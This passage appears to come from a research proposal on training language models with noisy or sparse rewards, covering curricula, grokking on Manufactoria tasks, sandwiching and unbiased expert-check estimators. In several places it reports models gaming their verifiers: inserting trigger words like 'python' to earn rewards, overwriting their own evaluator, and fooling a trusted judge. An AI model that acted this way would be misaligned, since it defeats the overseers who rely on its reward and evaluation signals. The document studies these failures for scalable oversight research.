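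All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of length three, where the model began with a success rate of about 20 per cent, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs. The failure of Rewarding Progress is the most informative. Prakash and Buvanesh tried scoring steps with models that solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs, which gave at least half of the steps a non-zero score. The model being trained still learned nothing useful, and its answers often became repetitive. They suspect that it behaved too differently from the scoring model for the scores to help.

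Without any change to the algorithm, the model learned to solve the hard graphs when half of the training graphs were easier ones with five branches of length five. Easier graphs with two branches of length five did not help, because the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of length two did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a connection. Mixing the hard graphs and all three easier kinds in equal parts also worked, so an experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which examples will help.

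The model that solved 65 per cent of the hard graphs had trained only on five-by-five graphs. So most of the ability came from rewards on easier graphs, and the rewards on the hard graphs may have contributed little. An experiment that adds noise only to the rewards on hard graphs could find that the model tolerates a lot of noise simply because training barely depended on those rewards.

### Invented programs and a sudden rise

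*RL Grokking Recipe* trains a model on programming tasks that it never solves before training. The tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The researchers wrote a new text language for the game. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on what it finds, or add a colour to the end. In the HAS family of tasks, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others.

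The prompt explains the new language, and recognising a sequence this way is textbook computer science. On the earlier scale of novelty, HAS is probably a new combination of known steps rather than a new procedure.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved no HAS task in 128 tries. Rewarding it only when it passed every test produced no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with the rate of full solutions still below 0.01 per cent.

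Training succeeded when the model first warmed up on partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. It solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. The paper calls this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long flat phase. Nemotron-14B, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern on HAS.

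If only a complete solution counts, partial credit is a kind of wrong reward, because a program that passes eight of ten tests gets 0.8 for a wrong answer. These errors are systematic, but they help when passing more tests means the program is closer to a solution. On a harder family, PREPEND, the same warm-up slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never produced a full solution.

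The researchers also tried several changes to the recipe:

- **Replaying successes.** Adding up to three earlier correct answers when a task came up again brought the rise forward but slowed the later improvement.
- **Feedback.** Showing the model which tests it had failed, and letting it continue, also brought the rise forward but made training less stable.
- **Related tasks instead of partial credit.** Training on basic families and then on REGEX, another pattern-matching family, led to near mastery of HAS. Replacing REGEX with COMPR, a number-comparison family of similar difficulty, did not.

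The published settings list only one random seed, so nobody knows how much the length of the flat phase varies between seeds. In a run on REGEX tasks, performance later collapsed even with clean rewards, so a late collapse in a noisy run might not be caused by the noise.

### Starting from part of a solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) puts the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt and asks the model to continue. For each problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening that led the base model to at least one correct answer. Half of the training prompts included this opening. The updates applied only to the model's own text, so the model was never trained to copy the human part.

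They trained on 256 of the problems chosen for 128 failures. These are the results, in per cent, on the hard problems without any help in the prompt:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Hard problems only | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Hard problems, half with an opening | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Hard and 256 easier problems | 8.2 | 23.8 |
| The same, with openings | 14.3 | 38.9 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easier problems | 2.2 | 25.1 |
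| The same, with openings | 14.0 | 36.4 |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 |

Plain reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in pass@1, which is consistent with the model starting at about one success in 175 tries rather than zero. The openings helped more with pass@16. These scores are for the training problems, so the model may have memorised some answers. Memorisation cannot explain the difference on HMMT 2025, a separate contest, where pass@1 was 37.8 per cent with openings and 31.0 per cent without.

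Qu and colleagues think the openings help because the model goes back over the given steps as it reasons, and so learns to reach similar points by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It then did better on prompts with an opening and worse on prompts without one, as their explanation predicts.

### Do easier problems help or hurt?

In the table above, adding easier problems worsened results on hard ones, the opposite of what Prakash and Buvanesh found. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which training improves performance mainly on problems that already earn rewards and slows progress on the rest. Part of the damage may simply come from less practice on the hard problems. With about 1,000 easier problems in the mix, only a fifth of the prompts were hard, so the model practised each hard problem much less in a run of the same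 length.

Prakash and Buvanesh's easy problems were smaller versions of the hard task, while Qu and colleagues' were other mathematics problems that the model solved about 30 per cent of the time. In a small experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly and an unrelated one slowed it a great deal. The contrast between REGEX and COMPR also suggests that the easy tasks must exercise the skill the hard task needs.

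The size of the step between easy and hard matters too. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a one-layer transformer that can already perform each step of a task and has to learn to chain them. For a problem with L steps, the learning signal is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ measures how strongly the model prefers the right next step to an arbitrary wrong one. If Δ is 0.8, the signal from a 5-step problem is about 800 times as strong as the signal from a 35-step one. Once the model masters the short problems, 1 − Δ is small and their signal fades as well. If the long problems are still out of reach by then, training stalls.

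Their simulations were consistent with this. When training included problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on each length led to progress on the next. With only 5-step and 35-step problems, success on the longer ones stayed near zero throughout, even though they were shorter than the 45-step problems in the first mixture. They saw similar effects when training Qwen models to multiply long numbers. Mixtures with large gaps between lengths led to long delays or lasting plateaus.

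The theory also shows that even a perfect answer key can give misleading rewards during the flat phase. Before the model can chain the steps, most of its rewards on long problems come from guesses that reach the right final answer through wrong steps, and it learns nothing from them. A noise experiment should therefore use a task whose answers are hard to guess, such as writing a program, so that nearly all the misleading rewards come from the noise the experimenter added.

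### Adding false positives before or after the first successes

HAS after its warm-up is a good starting point. Each training step samples 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 is right and that the verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers at random. A right answer then appears about once every 130 steps, while the verifier rewards nearly eight wrong answers per step, which makes about 1,000 false rewards for each true one.

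J is still 0.99, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts eventual success. Their growth equation, corrected for groups of 16, implies that average progress slows by only about 5 per cent. But averaging out the randomness takes about a thousand times as many samples, and almost all of the danger comes from that randomness.

By the time 1 per cent of answers are right, the same verifier gives only about one false reward for each true one, so noise should do less harm. The experiment can test this by changing when the noise occurs:

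1. **Clean rewards throughout.**
2. **Early noise.** Wrong answers earn false rewards for the first 200 steps after the warm-up, and rewards are clean from then on.
3. **Late noise.** Rewards are clean until 1 per cent of answers are right, then noisy for 200 steps.
4. **Noise throughout.**
5. **Random rewards.** Every answer, right or wrong, has a 1 per cent chance of a reward.

The dividing line is a 1 per cent success rate rather than the first success because the timing of a single success is mostly luck. An exact checker that is not used to compute the rewards should determine when the model crosses this line. The noisy arms should also run with false positive rates of 5 and 10 per cent.

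Both hypotheses predict that early noise does more harm than late noise. An experimenter can distinguish them by repeating the clean and early-noise arms with ten times as many problems per step, which averages out more of the randomness. The larger batch should restore much of the progress that early noise prevented if a J above zero is enough for learning, but should make little difference if a model tolerates noise only where it already has the ability.

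One experimental arm should also test false negatives, because a rejected success means waiting another 130 steps. False negatives may be common on these tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 49 per cent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent on the easiest.

Another arm should use systematic errors, for example by removing some of the tests so that the verifier always accepts certain wrong programs. If the model never writes a correct program, these wrong programs are the only ones that reliably earn a reward, and the model will probably learn to write them. Gupta and Joshi report a similar danger with models that could overwrite their own evaluator. The models learned to do so most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

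### How noise enters the recipes themselves

Noise can do extra damage in recipes that use the verifier for more than scoring answers, such as those that replay earlier "successes" during training. With 1,000 false rewards for each true one, nearly every replayed answer is wrong. Replay also makes random errors persist, because the same wrong answer earns credit again each time its problem comes up.

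POPE uses the verifier to choose the opening of the solution. If the experimenter tries each opening 16 times, a 1 per cent false positive rate gives a useless opening a 15 per cent chance of passing at least once. Recipes like DAPO that keep only groups with mixed rewards would fill nearly every batch with groups that the verifier had scored incorrectly. The experimenter should therefore run one version with noise only in the training rewards and another that also uses the noisy verifier to select openings and groups.

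When training mixes easy and hard graphs, one arm should add noise only to rewards on the hard graphs and another only to rewards on the easy ones. The model seems to acquire most of its skill on the easy graphs, so noise there could do more harm, even though true rewards are more common on them.

### What would count as tolerance

In training on HAS, a run's score either rises sharply or stays near zero, so an average final score would be misleading. If half the runs reach 100 per cent and the rest stay at zero, the average is 50 per cent, even though no run scored that. A better measure is the share of runs whose scores rise sharply within a fixed limit, such as three times as long as a clean run typically takes. The recipe tolerates a given noise rate if about as many noisy runs as clean ones do so within that limit.

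Ten runs per arm would reveal only large differences. If all ten runs with clean rewards succeed, at least five with noisy rewards must fail for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The recipe must also work reliably with clean rewards, which rules out PREPEND.

A thousand steps on Manufactoria took 16 H100 processors about three days, or about 1,150 processor-hours. Ten runs of that length in each of the five arms above would take about 58,000 hours, not counting the larger batches and extra noise rates. The graph experiments took at most 96 hours each, so a first study should use graphs.

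### Slow discovery or none?

A run that ends without a success may have needed only a little longer. Even if its last 300,000 answers are all wrong, the success rate could be as high as 1 in 100,000 and rising. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of undetected progress, because practice on short problems keeps improving the skill that long ones need.

The "handoff curve" that Qu proposes in *Primitives and Paths* is one way to detect progress on these tasks. The experimenter gives the model the first few steps of a known solution, measures how often it finishes correctly, and repeats this with more or fewer steps. If the model needs less help as training goes on, it is making progress even though it never succeeds alone. The random-reward arm shows how much the curve moves when the reward carries no information about correctness.

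The experimenter can also track the probability the model assigns to a known correct program. This needs no successful samples, but it can miss progress towards a different correct program.

The most direct check is to switch a failed noisy run to clean rewards and compare how long it takes to improve with how long a clean run takes from the warmed-up model. If the switched run improves sooner, the noisy phase had made hidden progress. If it takes about as long, the noisy phase probably achieved nothing, and if it takes longer or never improves, the noise did damage. This check also needs several seeds.

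### How elicitation comes back in

The recipes make success common enough for rewards to have an effect, and in doing so may bring out an ability the model already had. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a model had failed every attempt at 98 mathematics problems. When the prompt included a simpler, related problem, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose to 46.9 per cent without any training. A judging model checked that the simpler problem did not reveal the solution, but the simpler problem could still have suggested a method.

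Partial credit, easier examples and solution openings could act as such hints. If they do, a successful run with noisy rewards shows only that the noise did not interfere with eliciting skills the model already had. Before training, the experimenter should try the hints on the base model, with far more samples than usual, and report separately on problems it solves only with them. This check will not exclude every latent skill, as the six hidden successes behind Gemma's improvement in *Primitives and Paths* show.

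Another useful control is to train with only the helpful part of the recipe. For the graphs, this means rewarding only the easy ones. For HAS, it means continuing with partial credit for as long as the full recipe runs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a few solutions written by a teacher model for problems near the limit of the trained model's ability, so the control is to train on those solutions without reinforcement learning. If a control does as well as the full recipe, the model learned little from the noisy rewards on the hard task, and the full recipe's success is poor evidence of noise tolerance.

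## Sandwiching with sparse expert checks

In most of the designs so far, the experimenter has an exact checker and adds errors to it. Sandwiching experiments instead imitate work that only experts can assess, where a weaker judge has to provide most of the supervision.

### The original protocol

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed the idea into a protocol and tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The name refers to the model's position between two groups, since it is more capable than typical people at some task but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or their writings. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts grade the result and compare it with what the model achieves under expert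 supervision. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice.

Bowman and colleagues simplified this in two ways. Their participants could talk to the model but not train it, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialised knowledge. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that participants could not read the whole story. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

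| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and model together did better than either alone, but the experiment was small and its conditions were somewhat favourable. Each task had only four participants after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group, and participants saw the correct answer after every question. They were also sometimes too trusting. When the group's vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

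### A model that starts as a novice

This protocol tests elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can already do. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on some good examples, makes it perform well. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a related experiment in which a small model supervises a large one, and the ceiling is the large model's performance when trained on true labels. That experiment also aims to elicit everything the large model can already do.

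The experiment can test learning only if the model initially fails the task, even with heavy sampling, good prompts and a short fine-tuning run. Experts check a small share of the outputs during training. Their verdicts on all other outputs stay hidden until the end, so nobody can use them to set rewards, pick a checkpoint or decide when to stop.

The weak judge may know more than the model at the start of such a run and less by the end. If the judge's error rate is measured on the model's clumsy early mistakes, it may be too low for the subtler mistakes that come later. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, caught 68 per cent of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong one's.

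### Missing rewards and wrong rewards

When no expert checks an output, the trainer can either leave it out of the update or use the judge's score as its reward. Leaving it out treats the reward as missing, which wastes data but doesn't favour any kind of mistake as long as the experts check outputs at random. Using the judge's score keeps every output in the update but also trains the model on the judge's errors.

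Missing rewards are harmless on average only if the trainer knows how likely each output was to get a check. If experts prefer to check short outputs because they take less time, the model will be rewarded for its short successes more often than its long ones and may learn to write short outputs.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) selects the most common of a model's sampled answers, then tries to prove it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the proof succeeds, samples that match this answer earn a reward. If the attempt is inconclusive, the method sets this answer aside and gives the others rewards that average zero. Gupta and Joshi report that checking the majority answer in Lean nearly matched ground-truth rewards, with averages across nine benchmarks of 35.40 and 35.56, respectively, for one model. This is encouraging for sparse trusted checks, but the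 method needs a domain with formal proofs.

### Two unbiased rewards from a few checks

A trainer can use sparse checks without introducing any bias. Suppose that experts check each output with probability a, chosen at random. Let r be the expert's verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), w the judge's verdict on the same scale, and c a marker that is 1 if the expert checks the output and 0 otherwise. There are two natural rewards:

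check-only reward = c × r / a

corrected judge reward = w + c × (r − w) / a

Because c equals 1 with probability a, the average of c / a is 1. For every output, the check-only reward therefore averages r, the expert's reward. The corrected judge reward averages w + (r − w), which is also r, however bad the judge is.

They differ in how much they vary. The variance of c / a is (1 − a) / a. For a given output, this is multiplied by r² in the check-only reward and by (r − w)² in the corrected judge reward. The first of these squares is 1 for the share s of outputs that are right. The other is 1 for the share d on which judge and expert disagree. Adding the ordinary variation between right and wrong outputs gives

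variance of the check-only reward = s(1 − s) + s(1 − a) / a

variance of the corrected judge reward = s(1 − s) + d(1 − a) / a

The judge therefore helps only if d is smaller than s, that is, if it disagrees with the expert less often than the model succeeds. A judge that rejected every answer would disagree with the expert only on the right ones, so its d would equal s. A novice has to make fewer errors than that judge to be useful in this form, which is a demanding standard.

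Suppose the expert checks 5 per cent of outputs, 2 per cent of outputs succeed, and the judge disagrees with the expert on 30 per cent. The factor (1 − a) / a is then 19. The check-only reward has a variance of 0.0196 + 0.02 × 19 = 0.40, and the corrected judge reward has a variance of 0.0196 + 0.3 × 19 = 5.72. Using the judge makes the variance about 14 times as large, so the trainer would need about 14 times as many outputs to estimate the average reward equally well.

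### Rescaling the judge

The remedy is to give the judge less weight. With a scale λ in front of the judge's score, the reward becomes

λw + c × (r − λw) / a

This still averages r for any λ. In the variance, s or d gives way to the average of (r − λw)², which is

s − 2λ × (share of outputs that are right and accepted) + λ² × (share accepted)

This is smallest when λ is the share of judge-accepted outputs that are correct. At that value it can't exceed s, so the judge can no longer make things worse. The table gives the variances for three judges at the same success and check rates. Without a judge, the variance is 0.40.

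| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Disagreement | Unscaled judge | Best λ | Rescaled judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 5.72 | 0.045 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.92 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

Rescaling removes the penalty, but the judge with a 30 per cent error rate then lowers the variance by only 3 per cent. On a task the model nearly always fails, a judge saves much expert time only if it rarely accepts wrong answers.

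The same correction is the basis of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows that the unscaled version can be less precise than the trusted labels alone, but that tuning the scale makes it essentially never worse. A trainer would have to estimate λ from the checks. Using only checks from earlier batches keeps the reward unbiased, because λ then doesn't depend on which of the current outputs the experts check.

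Even the best scale leaves the trainer short of information. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that, except in a special case of perfect correlation, the variance of such unbiased updates has a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of expert labels. Adding more unchecked outputs cannot get below it. They propose to accept some bias and give the expert correction a weight of

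B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias and S is the variance that remains after making the best use of the judge. If the judge is nearly unbiased, this weight is close to 0 and the trainer mostly trusts the judge. If the bias is large, the weight approaches 1 and the method becomes unbiased again. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in several kinds of post-training, including GRPO. For a novice, the danger is that the judge's bias may grow as the model discovers its weaknesses, while the trainer has only a few checks with which to notice.

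### Which outputs to check

At a success rate of 1 per cent, 2,000 random checks confirm about 20 right answers, though by chance the number could easily be as low as 11 or as high as 29. The other 1,980 or so checks mark particular answers as wrong, and the model can learn little from them about what a right answer looks like.

Checking only outputs that the judge accepts would confirm more right answers. With the three judges in the table, 2,000 such checks would find about 46, 167 and 952. But the experts would never see a right answer that the judge rejects, so if the judge always rejects some correct method, the model could not learn that method from the checks.

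A compromise is to give every output some chance of being checked, with a higher chance for promising ones, and divide each verdict by that output's chance instead of by a. For the check-only reward, the variance is smallest when this chance is proportional to the square root of the probability that the output is right. In the example with 2 per cent success and the poorest judge, experts would check about 8 per cent of the outputs the judge accepts and 3.6 per cent of those it rejects. This lowers the variance by 15 per cent without increasing the expected number of checks, so the poor judge is more useful for choosing which outputs experts check than for scoring outputs.

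*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a related problem, how to find one verified answer using as few resources as possible. The search algorithm gets an easily computed score for each candidate, but not the probability that a candidate with that score will pass verification. It has to estimate this probability while using up its verification budget. A trainer has the same problem, and the model's outputs also keep changing.

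### Buying labels for some of the problems

In the closest existing experiment, *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics. They obtained true answers for 20 per cent of the training problems and used the model's own majority answer as the label for others. Their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers during the run, using features such as the spread and lengths of the sampled answers. One predicts whether the majority answer is right. The other predicts how much a true label would change the GRPO advantages in doubtful cases. CARE keeps the most reliable majority labels, obtains true labels where the predicted change is largest, and drops the rest of the problems.

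These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Majority labels only | 20% true labels, random | 20% true labels, CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Training remained stable with CARE, but labels for random problems barely helped, and those runs still collapsed. This difference can't be attributed to the choice of labels alone, because CARE also drops doubtful majority labels, while the random arm trains on all of them.

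In another arm, Wang and colleagues used the true answers to pick the problems where a label would change the advantages most, and kept the majority labels for the rest. This selection largely prevented collapse and raised the scores of the two larger models to 35.0 and 39.5, still well short of CARE. For the smallest model, it did no better than random choice. Every selection rule, including random choice, did better when they trained on the bought labels alone than when they added the majority labels, so for these models, giving no reward worked better than giving one that was often wrong.

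CARE did worse without the reliable majority labels, and also when it acquired labels for a random selection of the doubtful cases. So both filtering the majority labels and choosing which doubtful cases to label contributed to its performance.

Other studies disagree about which problems to label. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) argues for labelling the problems the model is most uncertain about. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that classic uncertainty-based rules do no better than random choice, though their own rule, using 30 per cent of the data, matched training on the full dataset. Choosing by uncertainty also failed to prevent collapse in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

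The experiment differs from sandwiching a novice in two important ways. A bought label gives the answer to a problem, so it scores all of the model's attempts at that problem, while an expert check covers only one output. The models also solved many such problems before training, including 31 to 55 per cent of MATH-500.

The classifiers would have far fewer useful examples to learn from on a task where the model is a novice. If a group of eight contains no right answer, a true label makes every advantage zero, which prevents a harmful update but teaches the model nothing positive. True labels are more useful for groups in which a right answer was outvoted, but these would be rare.

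### When the model learns to exploit the judge

The judge's errors matter most when the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums of decimal numbers. They set the difficulty so that their models started at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached 90 per cent with a perfect verifier. They then made the verifier accept certain wrong answers.

In one version, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy levelled off too low. Accepting only near misses on one side of the correct answer made the results worse, even though it reduced the number of false positives at the start. In other versions, a keyword was enough to earn the reward. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models inserted it into mostly sound reasoning and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python",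 the models in the runs that collapsed wrote code-like text with a made-up output.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure whether outputs containing a trigger are better or worse than average under true rewards. Common triggers that go with bad answers lead to collapse, while rare ones usually die out because the correct rewards favour answers without them. A novice model would lack this protection, because when every answer in a group is wrong, the correct rewards don't favour any of them, and even a rare trigger could spread.

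They also tested how often a trusted verifier is needed. When it was used on one step in ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but it slowed the collapse without preventing it. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. By that point the faulty verifier accepted everything, so it provided no gradient and the model learned only from the trusted steps.

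Using the trusted verifier at one step in ten corresponds to checking 10 per cent of outputs, and at every second step to 50 per cent, both well above the 5 per cent in the example. But these runs used the faulty scores at full value whenever the verifier was absent, whereas the corrected judge reward cancels them on average by subtracting them on checked outputs. With an unscaled judge and 5 per cent checks, a wrong answer with a trigger earns 1 if unchecked and 1 − 20 = −19 if checked, so its average reward is zero.

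Standard GRPO would undo this correction when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and four contain the trigger. If the experts check none of those four, which happens 81 per cent of the time, the triggered answers get an advantage of +1. If they check one, its reward of −19 also inflates the standard deviation, so the average advantage of the four is only −0.31. Over many groups, triggered answers get an average advantage of about +0.75, although their average reward is zero. Trainers should therefore subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does.

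### Written feedback from an expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert time it saves to have the expert explain verdicts as well as give them. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both cases, a copy of the model being trained served as the routine judge, and the researchers periodically updated that copy with the expert's written comments on new outputs.

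They measured the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, where the full improvement came from training directly on the expert's scores:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback added to the judge's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

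Fine-tuning the judge worked, but for Haiku, adding feedback to the prompt was no better than using the judge without feedback. The written comments were essential. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned a Qwen judge on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as a version that had recovered the full improvement, the model began to exploit the judge within 200 steps of every update.

Comments could be even more useful for a novice. Experts reject 1,980 of the 2,000 answers they check, and a rejection alone rules out only one answer. Adding a comment such as "the verb should agree with the object" gives the novice a rule that applies to many answers.

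The results do not show that feedback can teach a new ability. Ye and Benton describe their aim as eliciting abilities, and both models could presumably already write stories or plans of some quality. Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds per method. The same expert model trained and evaluated each system, so a habit that the expert wrongly scored highly would have counted as an improvement. They also tried to select informative outputs for feedback, using the judge's uncertainty or its disagreement with the expert, but this did no better than random selection.

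### Finding a domain where models are still novices

A low published score is not enough to choose the domain, because models improve month by month. The experimenter should test the chosen model just before the study and accept a domain only if

- the model succeeds in no more than 1 or 2 per cent of tries, even after the full elicitation budget;
- two experts who work separately nearly always agree;
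- training on an expert verdict for every output clearly improves the model.

One candidate is translation into a language with hardly any published text. Fluent speakers would be the experts, and would accept a translation only if it is grammatical and keeps the meaning. The prompt would include the dictionary entries for each sentence, because no model could discover a vocabulary by trial and error. The model would still have to learn the grammar. The judge could be another model given a short sketch of that grammar. Some current models may already do this well, in which case the experimenter would need longer sentences or a different domain, such as a company's unpublished programming language.

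The study should start with a language invented after the model's pretraining, as the zorn tables were. A program that implements the grammar can then do the expert's checks at almost no cost, so researchers can run every arm many times before paying human experts.

### The arms

Suppose that each training run samples 40,000 outputs.

| Arm | Reward during training | Expert checks per run |
|---|---|---|
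| All-expert ceiling | the expert's verdict on every output | 40,000 |
| Judge alone | the judge's verdict on every output | 0 |
| Checks alone | the check-only reward, at check rates of 1, 5 and 20 per cent | 400, 2,000 or 8,000 |
| Judge and checks | the rescaled judge's score plus the correction, at the same rates | the same |
| Random rewards | as in "checks alone", with a random draw in place of each verdict | 0 |

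Both arms with sparse checks need a version with random checks and a version with chosen checks. In the chosen version, the experimenter could reserve half of the checks for random outputs and direct the rest towards promising ones, dividing each verdict by the output's total chance of selection. The experimenter could also use the random half to track the judge's error rates on the model's current outputs. With 100 random checks of wrong answers, a false positive rate of 50 per cent could be estimated to within about 10 percentage points.

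For the random-reward control, as in the grid, the draw should accept outputs as often as the experts do in the matching run.

The experimenter can also vary the judge when the program is the expert. One judge could err at random 30 per cent of the time, another 10 per cent, and a third could have a flaw that the model can exploit, such as accepting any sentence with a certain word ending. In the study with human experts, the experimenter could try to improve the judge by letting it hear arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether hearing arguments gives a weaker judge better reward labels for a stronger model's answers than seeing the answers alone.

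In another arm, experts should spend the same number of hours writing translations instead of checking them. If a correct translation takes five times as long to write as to check, the time needed for 2,000 checks would produce 400 correct translations for fine-tuning. If the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the checks would confirm about 20. Unless training with sparse checks works better than fine-tuning on the experts' translations, developers would do better to ask experts for examples, at least until the model succeeds more often.

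Finally, the main arms need a comparison in which the same model translates into a language it knows well. Longer sentences can lower its starting success rate to match that in the unfamiliar language, with the judge's error rates held the same. If weak supervision works because of existing ability, sparse checks should recover much less of the gap in the unfamiliar language than in the familiar one.

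### The share of the gap recovered

The main outcome compares each arm with the judge alone and with the ceiling:

share of the gap recovered = (score with sparse checks − score with the judge alone) / (ceiling score − score with the judge alone)

If the judge alone brings the model to 10 per cent accuracy, sparse checks to 40 and full expert supervision to 60, the checks recover 60 per cent of the gap. The share is negative if the checks lower accuracy, and above 100 per cent if they raise it beyond what full expert supervision achieves.

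The share of the gap that a method recovers depends heavily on the baseline. For Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, CARE recovers 55 per cent of the gap between majority labels and true labels. Measured from the untrained model's score of 14.7, it recovers 85 per cent, because majority labels alone already achieve most of the gain. Ye and Benton measure from the untrained model, which is why their judge without feedback recovers 8 and 39 per cent. An experimenter should report both versions, because if the judge alone causes a collapse, almost any intervention will look impressive compared with it.

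The share is also unreliable when the gap is small. Suppose scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each arm has five runs. If the true share is 50 per cent and the gap is 40 points, the 95 per cent interval extends about 13 percentage points either way. With a gap of 20 points, it extends about 27.

### Expert errors and cost

When right answers are rare, even a small expert error rate can make many of the confirmed answers wrong. Suppose experts accept every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. At a 1 per cent success rate, 2,000 checks would then confirm about 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The all-expert ceiling has the same problem on a larger scale.

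Having a second expert recheck the 40 accepted outputs takes little extra work. If the two experts make independent mistakes, the expected number of wrong acceptances falls from 20 to 0.2. The reduction is smaller if they share misconceptions, as experts with the same training may. A second check also gives right answers another chance of being rejected, but that risk is usually worth taking at this success rate.

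The final evaluation should be done by experts whose verdicts weren't used in training and who don't know which arm an output came from. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to fool even the trusted judge used to evaluate it. A model trained on a few people's verdicts could likewise learn which errors those people tend to miss.

The cost is manageable for short outputs. If a check takes one minute and an expert earns 60 dollars an hour, each check costs a dollar. A run in which experts check 5 per cent of outputs then costs 2,000 dollars, and a ceiling run, in which they check every output, costs 40,000. Testing each trained model on 500 sentences, with two experts per sentence, adds 1,000 dollars.

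A study with human experts could have five runs each of the judge alone, random checks, chosen checks and random rewards, plus two ceiling runs. It would cost about $122,000, two thirds of it for the ceiling runs. With only two of them, the estimate of the ceiling would be uncertain, but they are hard to replace because without them the study couldn't measure how much there was to recover. For outputs that take an expert an hour to assess, such as research plans, the same study would cost about $7.3 million.

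### From simulated experts to people

A program with the grammar built in checks answers instantly and without fatigue, unlike a human expert. Ye and Benton's expert models are closer to people, since their scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but Ye and Benton still call this a simplification. Leike similarly warns about using small models to stand in for human supervisors.

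Expert checks are also slow. Five experts would need more than three working weeks to do the 40,000 checks of a ceiling run. If training continues in the meantime, the verdicts arrive for outputs from an older version of the model, but if training waits for them, the run takes as long as the checking. The simulated experiment can include the same delays to measure their effect.

In some domains, no one person can assess a whole output. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* considers experts in narrow fields who can say only that a particular option is wrong, such as a cardiologist who rules out heart disease without knowing the true diagnosis. It derives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy from these partial verdicts, and two ways to combine them with a small number of full verdicts. These methods work for questions with a fixed list of options, which translations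 and research plans do not have.

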